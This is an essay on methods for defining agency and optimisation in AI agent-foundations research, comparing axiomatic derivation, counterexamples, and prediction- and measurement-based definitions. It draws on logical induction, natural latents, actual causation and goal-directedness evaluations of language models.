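The example also shows how narrow a guarantee can be. Suppose the radio emits a pulse exactly when a secret bit differs from a random bit that the device's power consumption reveals. Neither the radio signal nor the power consumption alone has any mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who measures both can work it out. The theorem still holds, but the engineers have applied it to only part of what the adversary can observe. A true name protects against clever use of the variables in the model, but it can't ensure that the model includes the right variables.

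### Logical induction

A second example is reasoning about mathematics with limited time. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it should give every provable statement a probability of 1. Nobody can do this, and someone without time to calculate a very distant digit of π would sensibly say there is a 10% chance that it is 7, even though the digit can be calculated.

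Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues began with a list of properties they wanted such a reasoner to have. In *Logical Induction* (2016), they turned one of these into a precise criterion, proved that formal versions of ten others follow from it, and gave a computable algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the stock-market analogy on which the criterion is based. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% on some day, anyone may buy the share from it or sell the share to it for 50 cents that day. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits from it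 while risking only a limited loss.

Other properties follow fairly easily. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing a statement and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and exactly one of them pays a dollar, so he gains 20 cents each time and can repeat the trade forever. A logical inductor's probabilities for the two must therefore approach a total of 1. Or suppose a reasoner keeps charging 20 cents for shares in claims that a particular distant digit of π is 7, long before it can calculate the digits. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader who sells those shares will grow rich. The same kind of argument shows that a logical inductor is calibrated, learns patterns faster than it can prove them, and has a form of trust in its own later beliefs.

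This gives the criterion support that a list of desiderata lacks. Desirable properties may conflict, as the requirements for a measure of optimisation did in *Optimisation Measures*, but here the existence of the algorithm proves that the criterion is consistent. The criterion is also a single condition, introduced to capture resistance to exploitation, that turned out to imply properties that seem to have little to do with trading. A criterion made by joining ten desiderata with "and" would imply only what someone had put into it.

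However, the derived properties mostly concern the long run. A reasoner could have absurd beliefs for the first million days and still be a logical inductor, provided it recovered afterwards. The criterion also doesn't single out one set of probabilities the way Shannon's axioms single out one formula. It gives very little guidance on what a bounded reasoner should believe today. The theorems support the criterion as a definition of good reasoning over time, which may or may not be the concept a theory of agents needs.

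### Natural latents

Wentworth wanted a true name for abstraction, among other concepts, and he and David Lorell have since proposed a related definition. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Two people may predict the same observations but explain them with quite different hidden variables, or "latents". For example, a physicist might explain the behaviour of a gas by its temperature, while someone else tracks every molecule.

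Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions, which can be illustrated by two newspapers that print the same football score but whose contents are otherwise unrelated.

- Mediation: given the latent, the observations are independent. Once a reader knows the score, one newspaper tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each observation alone is enough to determine the latent. Either newspaper reveals the score.

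A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Many latents meet only one. For example, the rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates between them, but no single roll reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated regions of the gas all have the same temperature, and their detailed states are independent once that temperature is known.

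In the central result, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, and each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because each newspaper alone reveals Alice's latent, so the newspapers share that information. Bob's latent must contain whatever they share, including Alice's latent, because the newspapers are independent once he knows the value of his latent. The redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use the whole of the first newspaper as his latent, because the newspapers are independent once he knows everything in one of them, and he could equally use the second. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, each newspaper alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

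Most of the support for the definition comes from the "only if" part of the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under these assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee translation. If they had shown only that natural latents can be translated, someone could ask why they had not chosen weaker conditions. As with Shannon's coding theorem, a person can also understand the task without knowing the definition.

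The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into separate observations. Natural latents also don't always exist. If one newspaper occasionally misprints the score, so that every combination of printed scores is possible, nothing non-trivial can be learned with certainty from each paper alone, and there is no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove approximate versions, in which Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's if the conditions nearly hold. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. The two batches will usually have the same majority, so the majority result is nearly redundant, and the coin's bias nearly determines it.

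### One purpose at a time

One objection to judging a definition by its results is that it may give excellent results for one purpose and poor ones for another. Niven makes this objection to the coding argument for entropy. The argument assumes that people want to minimise the average length of a codeword, which is reasonable in coding but need not be elsewhere.

It need not be right even in coding. Suppose long codewords carry a disproportionate penalty, perhaps because they overflow a memory buffer, and each extra digit doubles the penalty. For the source with four letters, the codewords of Shannon's code have penalties of 2, 4, 8 and 8, giving an expected penalty of 4. The plain code with two digits per letter also has a penalty of 4, so Shannon's code no longer has an advantage. If each extra digit quadruples the penalty instead, the expected penalty is 22 for Shannon's code and 16 for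 the plain code.

In 1965 L. L. Campbell proved a coding theorem for the case where the penalty rises exponentially with codeword length. The limit on the best code is then a Rényi entropy instead of Shannon's entropy. The Rényi entropies are a family of measures that includes Shannon's as a special case, and Csiszár lists further uses for them in random search and cryptography. So if a coding theorem is enough to justify a measure of information, coding theorems justify more than one measure.

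This would not have troubled Carnap, but it means that a researcher can't defend a definition of "agent" just by pointing out that many theorems use it. Defining an agent as something that maximises expected utility lets researchers use a great deal of mathematics, much of it developed for economics. But theorems about markets don't show whether the definition helps anyone recognise a dangerous AI system.

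The other difficulty is that researchers have to choose a definition before they can prove anything with it. Shannon's readers had to wait only eight pages for the coding theorem, and the axioms gave them some reason to keep reading. In agent foundations, nobody knows how long the wait will be. Axioms may help at this stage. According to Csiszár, the axiomatic work on Rényi's measures came first and started the search that found uses for them. Lakatos's history of polyhedra suggests that the first definition need not be right, as long as people are willing to revise it when a proof fails.

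Altair's hoped-for theorem faces a further problem. It would conclude that a system that performs well has agent structure, so readers would have to care about agent structure already. In the coding theorem, by contrast, entropy answers a question about numbers of digits, which people already cared about. A second theorem could give readers a reason to care about agent structure by showing what a system with that structure will do in environments where nobody has tested it.

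## The case for testing definitions against examples

Even without a definition of "agent", readers will probably think that the noughts-and-crosses program that plans is more like an agent than the one that looks up its replies. Researchers can use such judgements as data. They propose a definition, look for a case where it gives an answer that people reject on reflection, revise the definition, and repeat. This is the most direct test of the similarity that Carnap wanted between a new concept and the old one.

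Axioms and judgments about examples both rest on intuition, so testing a definition against examples is not clearly less rigorous than deriving it from axioms. Shannon gave no proof of the grouping rule, one of his axioms for entropy, and his example with three outcomes probably persuades more readers than the general statement does.

Intuitions about particular cases can also be firmer than intuitions about general requirements. The additivity axiom for optimisation scores sounds harmless until someone notices that it rules out trade-offs between tasks. Most people would then give up the axiom rather than conclude that agents don't make trade-offs.

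### Bottle caps, livers and marbles

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) contains the best-known counterexamples in agent foundations. Filan worried that developers might train a neural network to do well at some task without realising that the trained network was searching for actions that score well by a different measure. He wanted a definition of optimisation that people could check against a program's source code before running it.

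Filan uses a bottle cap as a counterexample to an obvious definition of optimisation. Under this definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. Filan counts Yudkowsky's logarithmic measure as a definition of this type. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

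Yudkowsky's extra test, that attributing a goal must shorten the overall description, excludes the cap because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description. Filan is uncomfortable with this test because a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimiser. He also offers the example of his liver, which the test doesn't obviously exclude because a liver is hard to describe. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn no more money, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer. The definition therefore implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

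In the comments, readers tried to repair the definition. One pointed out that both objects are products of real optimisers and suggested that the definition identifies things "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan answered that his liver would then be downstream of something that optimises his income, and the earth's crust downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever people did to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. This suggests that success across many environments is what matters, which is also why Altair wants a varied environment class.

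*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physically closed system that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances on the way. The system must include both whatever does the optimising and whatever is being optimised. A team of builders with their materials qualifies, because they would rebuild a wall that a storm knocked down. A capped bottle of water doesn't, because nothing in the bottle would replace the water if someone poured it out. A liver and a bank account don't qualify either, because without the rest of the person they have no tendency towards a high balance.

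The definition still has awkward cases. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it is released, and rolls back if nudged. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* calls this "boring" optimisation. Most attempts at a definition will include any system with an attractor, a set of states that it settles into, although people are mostly interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive. One could accept the marble as a very weak optimiser, since it recovers from a nudge but not from someone tipping the bowl over. Measuring optimisation by degrees seems reasonable, but it doesn't give Filan what he wanted. Flint's definition applies to the builders and the house together, and doesn't identify which part contains the goal or how that part works. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that both avoided his counterexamples and referred to a system's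 internal mechanism.

Filan has also found counterexamples in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Suppose an autopilot plans a ship's route to port, and a second autopilot would take over and do equally well if the first one failed. The obvious definition compares how the ship does with and without the first autopilot. Since there is no difference, the first autopilot doesn't count as optimising anything, although it does all the planning.

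### Payroll programs and thermostats

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1996) used the same method to compare ten definitions of "agent". Their main test case was an ordinary payroll program. A definition that counts this program as an agent doesn't separate agents from programs in general. For example, a leading AI textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. Another definition required action in the real world, which excludes all software.

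Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses in the future. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition, both because its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again.

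This works for a typical payroll program, but suppose one runs by itself every month and reads its records of past payments to correct its mistakes. It then acts over time and affects its own later input, so whether it is an agent depends on whether it has "its own agenda", a phrase about as vague as the word "agent" itself.

A thermostat also satisfies Franklin and Graesser's definition, which they accept, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. By Altair's working hypothesis, a thermostat is not an agent because it has no world model and does no planning. The two verdicts needn't conflict, since Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest class of agents, which others could divide up later, while Altair wants to know what a system will do in untested environments. A thermostat is therefore a poor test case until someone says what the definition is for.

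It is sometimes right to keep a definition that conflicts with intuition. Biologists got better generalisations when they stopped counting whales as fish. Franklin and Graesser, by contrast, concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further restrictions. They also suspect that every definition they reviewed grew out of the examples its proposer had in mind, and say that theirs certainly did. If so, a definition's success on those examples is weak evidence for it.

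### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's survey of informal definitions was a way to avoid depending on one person's examples. They found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. In 2007 they combined these in their weighted sum of expected rewards, which *Agency*, an essay that attempts a similar definition for whole societies, writes as

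Υ(σ) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(μ, σ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(μ, σ) is agent σ's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

Most of the formula corresponds to the informal definitions. V measures success at a goal, and the sum covers a wide range of environments. But Legg and Hutter added the weights, since none of the informal definitions specified how much each environment should count. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally if the total is to be finite, and favouring simple ones is a version of Occam's razor.

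Like Yudkowsky's measure, Legg and Hutter's formula gives a planner and a look-up table the same score if they behave identically. Anyone who considers the planner more intelligent has a counterexample, although Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that they set out to measure what an agent can achieve, not how.

K depends on the choice of reference machine, which is a more damaging problem. Suppose environment A needs 10 bits and environment B needs 20, so A counts 1,024 times as much as B. On another machine, whose designer made B a built-in instruction, A might need 15 bits and B only 5, so B would count 1,024 times as much as A.

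For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any program for one machine will run on another with a translator of fixed length added. An extra hundred bits make little difference to a file of a million bits, but in Legg and Hutter's formula they divide an environment's weight by 2^100.

One consequence is Hibbard's result that a reference machine can make intelligence depend almost entirely on performance in one environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved more generally that for any computable policy, even one that repeats the same action forever, some reference machine makes the policy's intelligence as close to the maximum as one likes. The machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards the agent only until it first deviates from that policy. Conversely, Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, which scores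 highest on the machine it was built for, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is entirely subjective.

A simple reference machine might give a more sensible ranking than these contrived ones, but this is hard to make precise because measuring a machine's simplicity requires another reference machine. Examples can still rule out some of the machines that the formula allows. Most people would reject a machine that gives a high score to an agent that only repeats itself, and their reason would be a judgement about that example. But examples don't rule out enough machines, because two machines might both rank the obvious cases correctly but rank two capable AI systems in opposite orders.

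### What happened with actual causation

The ship with two autopilots resembles a puzzle about actual causation that philosophers have worked on for decades. Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one causes the other, as when taking an aspirin cures a patient's headache. A natural first definition is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In one counterexample, a trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the definition implies that the trainee's shot did not cause the death, but people generally agree that it did.

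Revising the definition to ignore the backup could create a problem in other examples. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. As in the backup case, an event determines which of two processes takes place, and either would have been enough. A definition that ignores the backup might also ignore the right-hand track, and so count the flip as a cause of the arrival.

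*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) examines how Holger Andreas and Mario Günther dealt with these two cases. Between 2020 and 2025, Andreas and Günther published seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers. In early papers they held that the cases differ in causal structure, and criticised other definitions for missing the difference. In later papers they relied partly on whether the events are abnormal. The supervisor's intention to kill, for example, is abnormal because it violates a moral norm.

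Beckers responds with the example of a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while her supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The example has the same structure as the one with the assassins, but the supervisor's intention violates no norm. The last three of the seven definitions therefore imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. Beckers argues that if the people who rely on these intuitions have changed their minds about them, the intuitions can't serve as fixed data.

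He also proves that the seventh definition is equivalent to the fifth, which Andreas and Günther had presented as a different type of account. The two definitions agree on every possible case within their framework, so no example could have favoured one over the other.

The history of two authors can't show that everyone's judgements are unstable. *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (Glymour et al., 2010) makes a broader objection, arguing that philosophers were generalising from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that cases with more causes produce new puzzles. The number of possible cases grows quickly as causes are added. If an outcome depends on two events that may or may not happen, there are four combinations of events and 2^4 = 16 possible rules for which combinations produce the outcome. With three events there are 256 rules, with four 65,536, and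 with five more than 4 billion. These counts don't include variations in timing or intermediate events.

The number of cases alone isn't decisive, since any law of physics also covers endless unchecked cases. But a physicist can check a new case by measurement. With five interacting events and an arbitrary rule, most people have no firm opinion about which events caused the outcome, so there is nothing to check the definition against. Glymour and colleagues also saw no reason to treat philosophers' judgements about such cases as authoritative. They concluded that the usual method won't find a correct account of causation, though they didn't rule out that one exists.

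### From cases to principles

Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens responded to the problem by starting from four general principles, which they proposed in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018).

- Dependence: if an outcome would not have happened without an event, the event is a cause of it.
- Contributing: a cause must be connected to its effect by a chain in which each step actually contributed to the next.
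- Preemption: an event is not a cause if its contribution came too late. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock shatters it first, Billy's throw is not a cause.
- Asymmetry: if an event is a cause of an outcome, its absence would not have been a cause of the same outcome. This excludes flipping the railway switch, because not flipping it would have brought the train to the station in just the same way.

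They say that one event "produces" another if a chain of contributions leads from the first to the second and none of those contributions came too late. They then define an event as a cause of an outcome if the event produced the outcome and its absence would not have produced the outcome.

This also lets them explain why people judge backups differently. On their view, the railway switch has the same structure as a case where Billy would throw only if Suzy didn't, but Billy might miss, whereas railway tracks rarely fail. If a model allows for Billy missing, Suzy's throw is a cause, because the bottle might have survived without it. If the model rules out a miss, her throw is not a cause. People who disagree about the bottle can now say whether they disagree about a principle or about whether Billy could miss.

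Arguing from principles is a real improvement on trading counterexamples, but it still relies on examples. Beckers and Vennekens introduce every principle with one, and their case for Asymmetry depends heavily on the railway switch. The principles also left two versions of the last condition, and they chose between them using a complicated case that they call exotic and give little weight. Their result is therefore weaker than a uniqueness theorem like Shannon's.

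In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Beckers later weakened one of the conditions. By then he could compare definitions by proving which general principles each one satisfies. His definition with Vennekens satisfies two of the three principles in the paper, while an older definition, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, satisfies only one. Such a proof covers all the billions of cases, including the ones nobody has an intuition about.

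In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) set test cases aside and asked why people would want a concept of actual causation at all. He answered that statements about what caused what help people to learn and communicate how a system works. For example, if someone isn't certain that Billy's throw would have worked as a backup, it is useful to know what would depend on Suzy's throw in a simpler model without that backup. He built a definition to serve this function, and its verdicts were almost identical to those of his earlier definition. Since he devised both, the match is only modest evidence for either, but it suggests that the intuitions about rocks and bottles reflected something useful. Asking why people want the concept would also help with thermostats, because whether to call one an agent depends on what people want to predict about it.

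## The case for judging a definition by prediction and measurement

One reason to call something an agent is that it helps people predict what it will do. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, people are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. A good definition of agency would then pick out the systems whose behaviour can be predicted this way, and researchers should be able to measure how well the predictions work.

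Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. We treat the system as if it were rational and expect it to do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Under the alternative, the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A game-playing computer is much easier to predict from its goal. For example, part of the Go program AlphaGo is a neural network that plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description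 of this network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The network does no explicit search, so Dennett's test can favour ascribing goals to a system that may lack a planning module. The test identifies agent-like behaviour, not agent structure.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into competing hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done to its next action. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal and assumes that the system takes the best actions for that goal, apart from some mistakes. Every hypothesis gives the observed behaviour some probability. Let A be the average of these probabilities over the agent hypotheses and D the average over the device hypotheses, each weighted by how plausible the hypotheses were in advance. If agents and devices were equally likely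 to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. On each of ten trials an experimenter puts cheese at one end, five times on the left and five times on the right, and the mouse always goes to it. The agent hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, the probability of ten successes is 1/11. The device hypothesis has two unknown rates, one for how the mouse responds to cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. Each set of five identical responses has a probability of 1/6, so the probability of both is 1/36. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the trials, the probability that the mouse is an agent is now 36/47, or about 77%. The agent hypothesis does better because one goal accounts for both responses, whereas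 the device hypothesis needs a separate rate for each.

If the mouse goes left on every trial instead, D is still 1/36. But under the agent hypothesis, half the trials are now mistakes, so A falls to 1/2,772, and the odds are 77 to 1 in favour of a device. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right, D and A are both 1/11, so the trials don't favour either hypothesis. Altair's reason for wanting a varied class of environments applies here too.

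Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent hypotheses had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and their devices responded only to the last move and whatever was directly ahead. When the system went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were hundreds of millions to 1 in favour of a device. The method still classified the system as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

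Another system headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The agent hypotheses predicted this less well than the device hypotheses when the agent's goal was fixed, but much better once the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Allowing this is sensible, since people do switch goals, but it changed the system's classification from device to agent even though its behaviour was the same. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability depends on the observer's assumptions, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

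The dependence is worse in the most general version, which allows every possible program as a device and favours short programs. Some of these programs contain a general-purpose planner. Adding such a planner to the description of an agent turns it into the description of a device and lengthens it by a fixed amount. The agent hypothesis can therefore never be ahead by more than that amount, however long the system behaves like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for slow computation, which restores some of the difference.

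### Would it act differently?

The comparison also considers only what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could then count as an agent. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

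Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the mouse a 30% chance. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times out of four, choosing left gives it a 70% chance. If the mouse has enough trials to notice the change and starts choosing left, it is an agent by this definition.

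Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned tests like these into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. Their proof assumes, among other things, that any agents present always choose the best policy for their goals and can learn about every change the experimenter makes. The theorem is therefore about finding ideal agents among ordinary mechanisms. It doesn't show that everything that adapts is an agent, and the algorithm can produce false positives when the assumptions don't hold.

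A thermostat fails the test because it applies the same rule after an electrician wires the heater backwards. But if its designers had known that the heater worked that way, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about a policy that developers train by trial and error and then freeze. Including the creation process takes account of where a look-up table's entries came from, which Altair's two conditions for excluding look-up tables do not. The verdict on a language model is less clear, because its weights are fixed after training but people can tell it that its actions now have different effects, as they would tell a human.

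Unlike Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, the definition can also separate the two programs that never lose at noughts and crosses, the planner and the table. If someone changes the rules, a planner that takes the rules as an input will play differently, while the table will give the same replies. But a larger table, with rows for every set of rules, would also pass this test, because the test still depends only on behaviour.

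Other researchers have adopted the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it as the basis for its account of "functional agency", which a system can have whether or not it is conscious.

### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make two main criticisms of this approach: it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that answer can depend on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", even when two models describe the same situation. Under their own measure, which is closer to Dennett's idea, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal improves predictions of its behaviour.

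To calculate the score, one first chooses a utility function. For a mouse with cheese to its left or right, this might be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every possible level of success, one then finds the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible, as measured by entropy. This assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal, and doesn't assume that the mouse is good at achieving that goal. One then measures how well each policy predicts the mouse's actual choices by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. The score is the highest of these averages minus the average for random guessing.

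If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its behavior does the same. That policy's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, though they mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

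They proved that the measure satisfies three desiderata.

- The score doesn't depend on the unit of utility. An existing method for inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property when applied directly to a given utility function. It would make the mouse seem more goal-directed if the researcher doubled the numbers assigned to the cheese.
- A system that acts at random scores zero, and one that always takes the only best action gets the maximum.
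- A system scores zero for any goal that it can't influence.

These three properties don't uniquely determine the measure, since the square of the score has them too, but checking for them does catch real mistakes. The measure also handles Filan's bottle cap well. The maximum score depends on how many actions are available, so a system with only one possible action can score at most log 1, or zero. But this works only if the researcher has already decided that a bottle cap has just one action.

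The choice of candidate goals has a large effect on the score. In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies in a grid with a cliff along one edge, first against the environment's built-in reward and then against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network found. A nearly optimal policy that took random actions a tenth of the time scored 2.4 against the built-in reward and 26.1 against the best-fitting function. They also compared optimal policies for goal areas of different sizes. The score against the built-in reward was half as high with the largest area as with the smallest, but the score against the best-fitting function hardly changed. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the built-in reward did.

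Allowing every possible goal would make the measure useless, because any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. Yudkowsky's measure has the same problem with a mind that supposedly wanted one particular sequence of coin flips. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the researcher exclude actions from the things a system may care about. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. The researcher therefore has to guess what the system might be trying to influence before measuring anything, and a low score may only mean that the guess was wrong.

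### Measurements on language models

Low success can have two causes. A system may not be trying very hard, or it may be trying but lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. The score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

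In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. The researchers test how accurately the model measures by asking it to estimate a single block's height, then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5, because it gains half as much over random choice as the simulated builder does. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged the model's abilities, so the score also provides a check on the method.

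Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, with three, four and five blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored so close to full marks that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

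The missing effort may not be a lack of goal-directedness. A model might measure well and plan well but still be bad at doing both in one task. Combining skills is arguably an ability too, and the method would count its absence as a lack of motivation.

Everitt and colleagues report that their measure was fairly consistent across tasks and agreed with two simpler ones: whether a model rebuilt a tower after it collapsed, and how many measurements the model made when it could stop at any time. These results are encouraging, but all three measures are of effort, and the same team applied them in the same simulated world. The team also warns that a language model may keep measuring because it is stuck in a loop.

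Agreement with the predictive measures is harder to get. Two mice might each reach the cheese 80% of the time. The first has a poor sense of smell and always goes where the smell seems to come from. The second always knows where the cheese is but wanders off in 20% of the trials. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the first mouse 1 and the second 0.6. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both 0.19 if the researcher's model includes the position of the cheese but not what the mouse smells. Adding the smell to the model raises the first mouse's score to 0.69 and leaves the second's at 0.19. The two approaches then agree about which mouse is more goal-directed, but only because the researcher knew what the first mouse could sense.

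Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to navigate to a goal square in text versions of grid mazes. The model made more mistakes when mazes were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also succeeded every time in another maze where it needed a key to open a door. These results fit the hypothesis that it was trying to reach the goal square.

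The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Perhaps it valued keys a little for their own sake, or perhaps it mistakenly expected to need one. Measures based on finding the goal that best fits a system's behaviour are likely to have trouble here, because a mistaken belief can produce the same moves as an extra desire.

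This is one reason to examine a system's beliefs directly. Arghal and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The researchers also found traces of plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in words, the map became less detailed and information about the next move became clearer.

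Results like these are much closer to the subject of Altair's hoped-for theorem, since they concern a world model and a plan inside a system. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that it guides the system's choices. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues considered this kind of inspection too immature to replace behavioural measures.

### Can experiments help to choose a definition?

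Altair doubts that such experiments would help with his own work. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he writes that powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for experiments. He adds that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, although researchers with other questions can learn from them. He thinks the field already has enough information about agents but lacks an understanding of it. He compares his work to the early theory of computation, which also needed little experiment.

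The commenter who wrote the longest reply argues that without tests, researchers could go on proving correct theorems about a formalism indefinitely and never find out that it is the wrong one for their question. Elegance is weak evidence that a formalism will be useful, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The commenter adds that humans and current language models are both somewhat agentic and available for study. If we can learn nothing about either from a theory of agency, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI systems. Researchers also lack data on the respects in which people and AI models are well described as agents.

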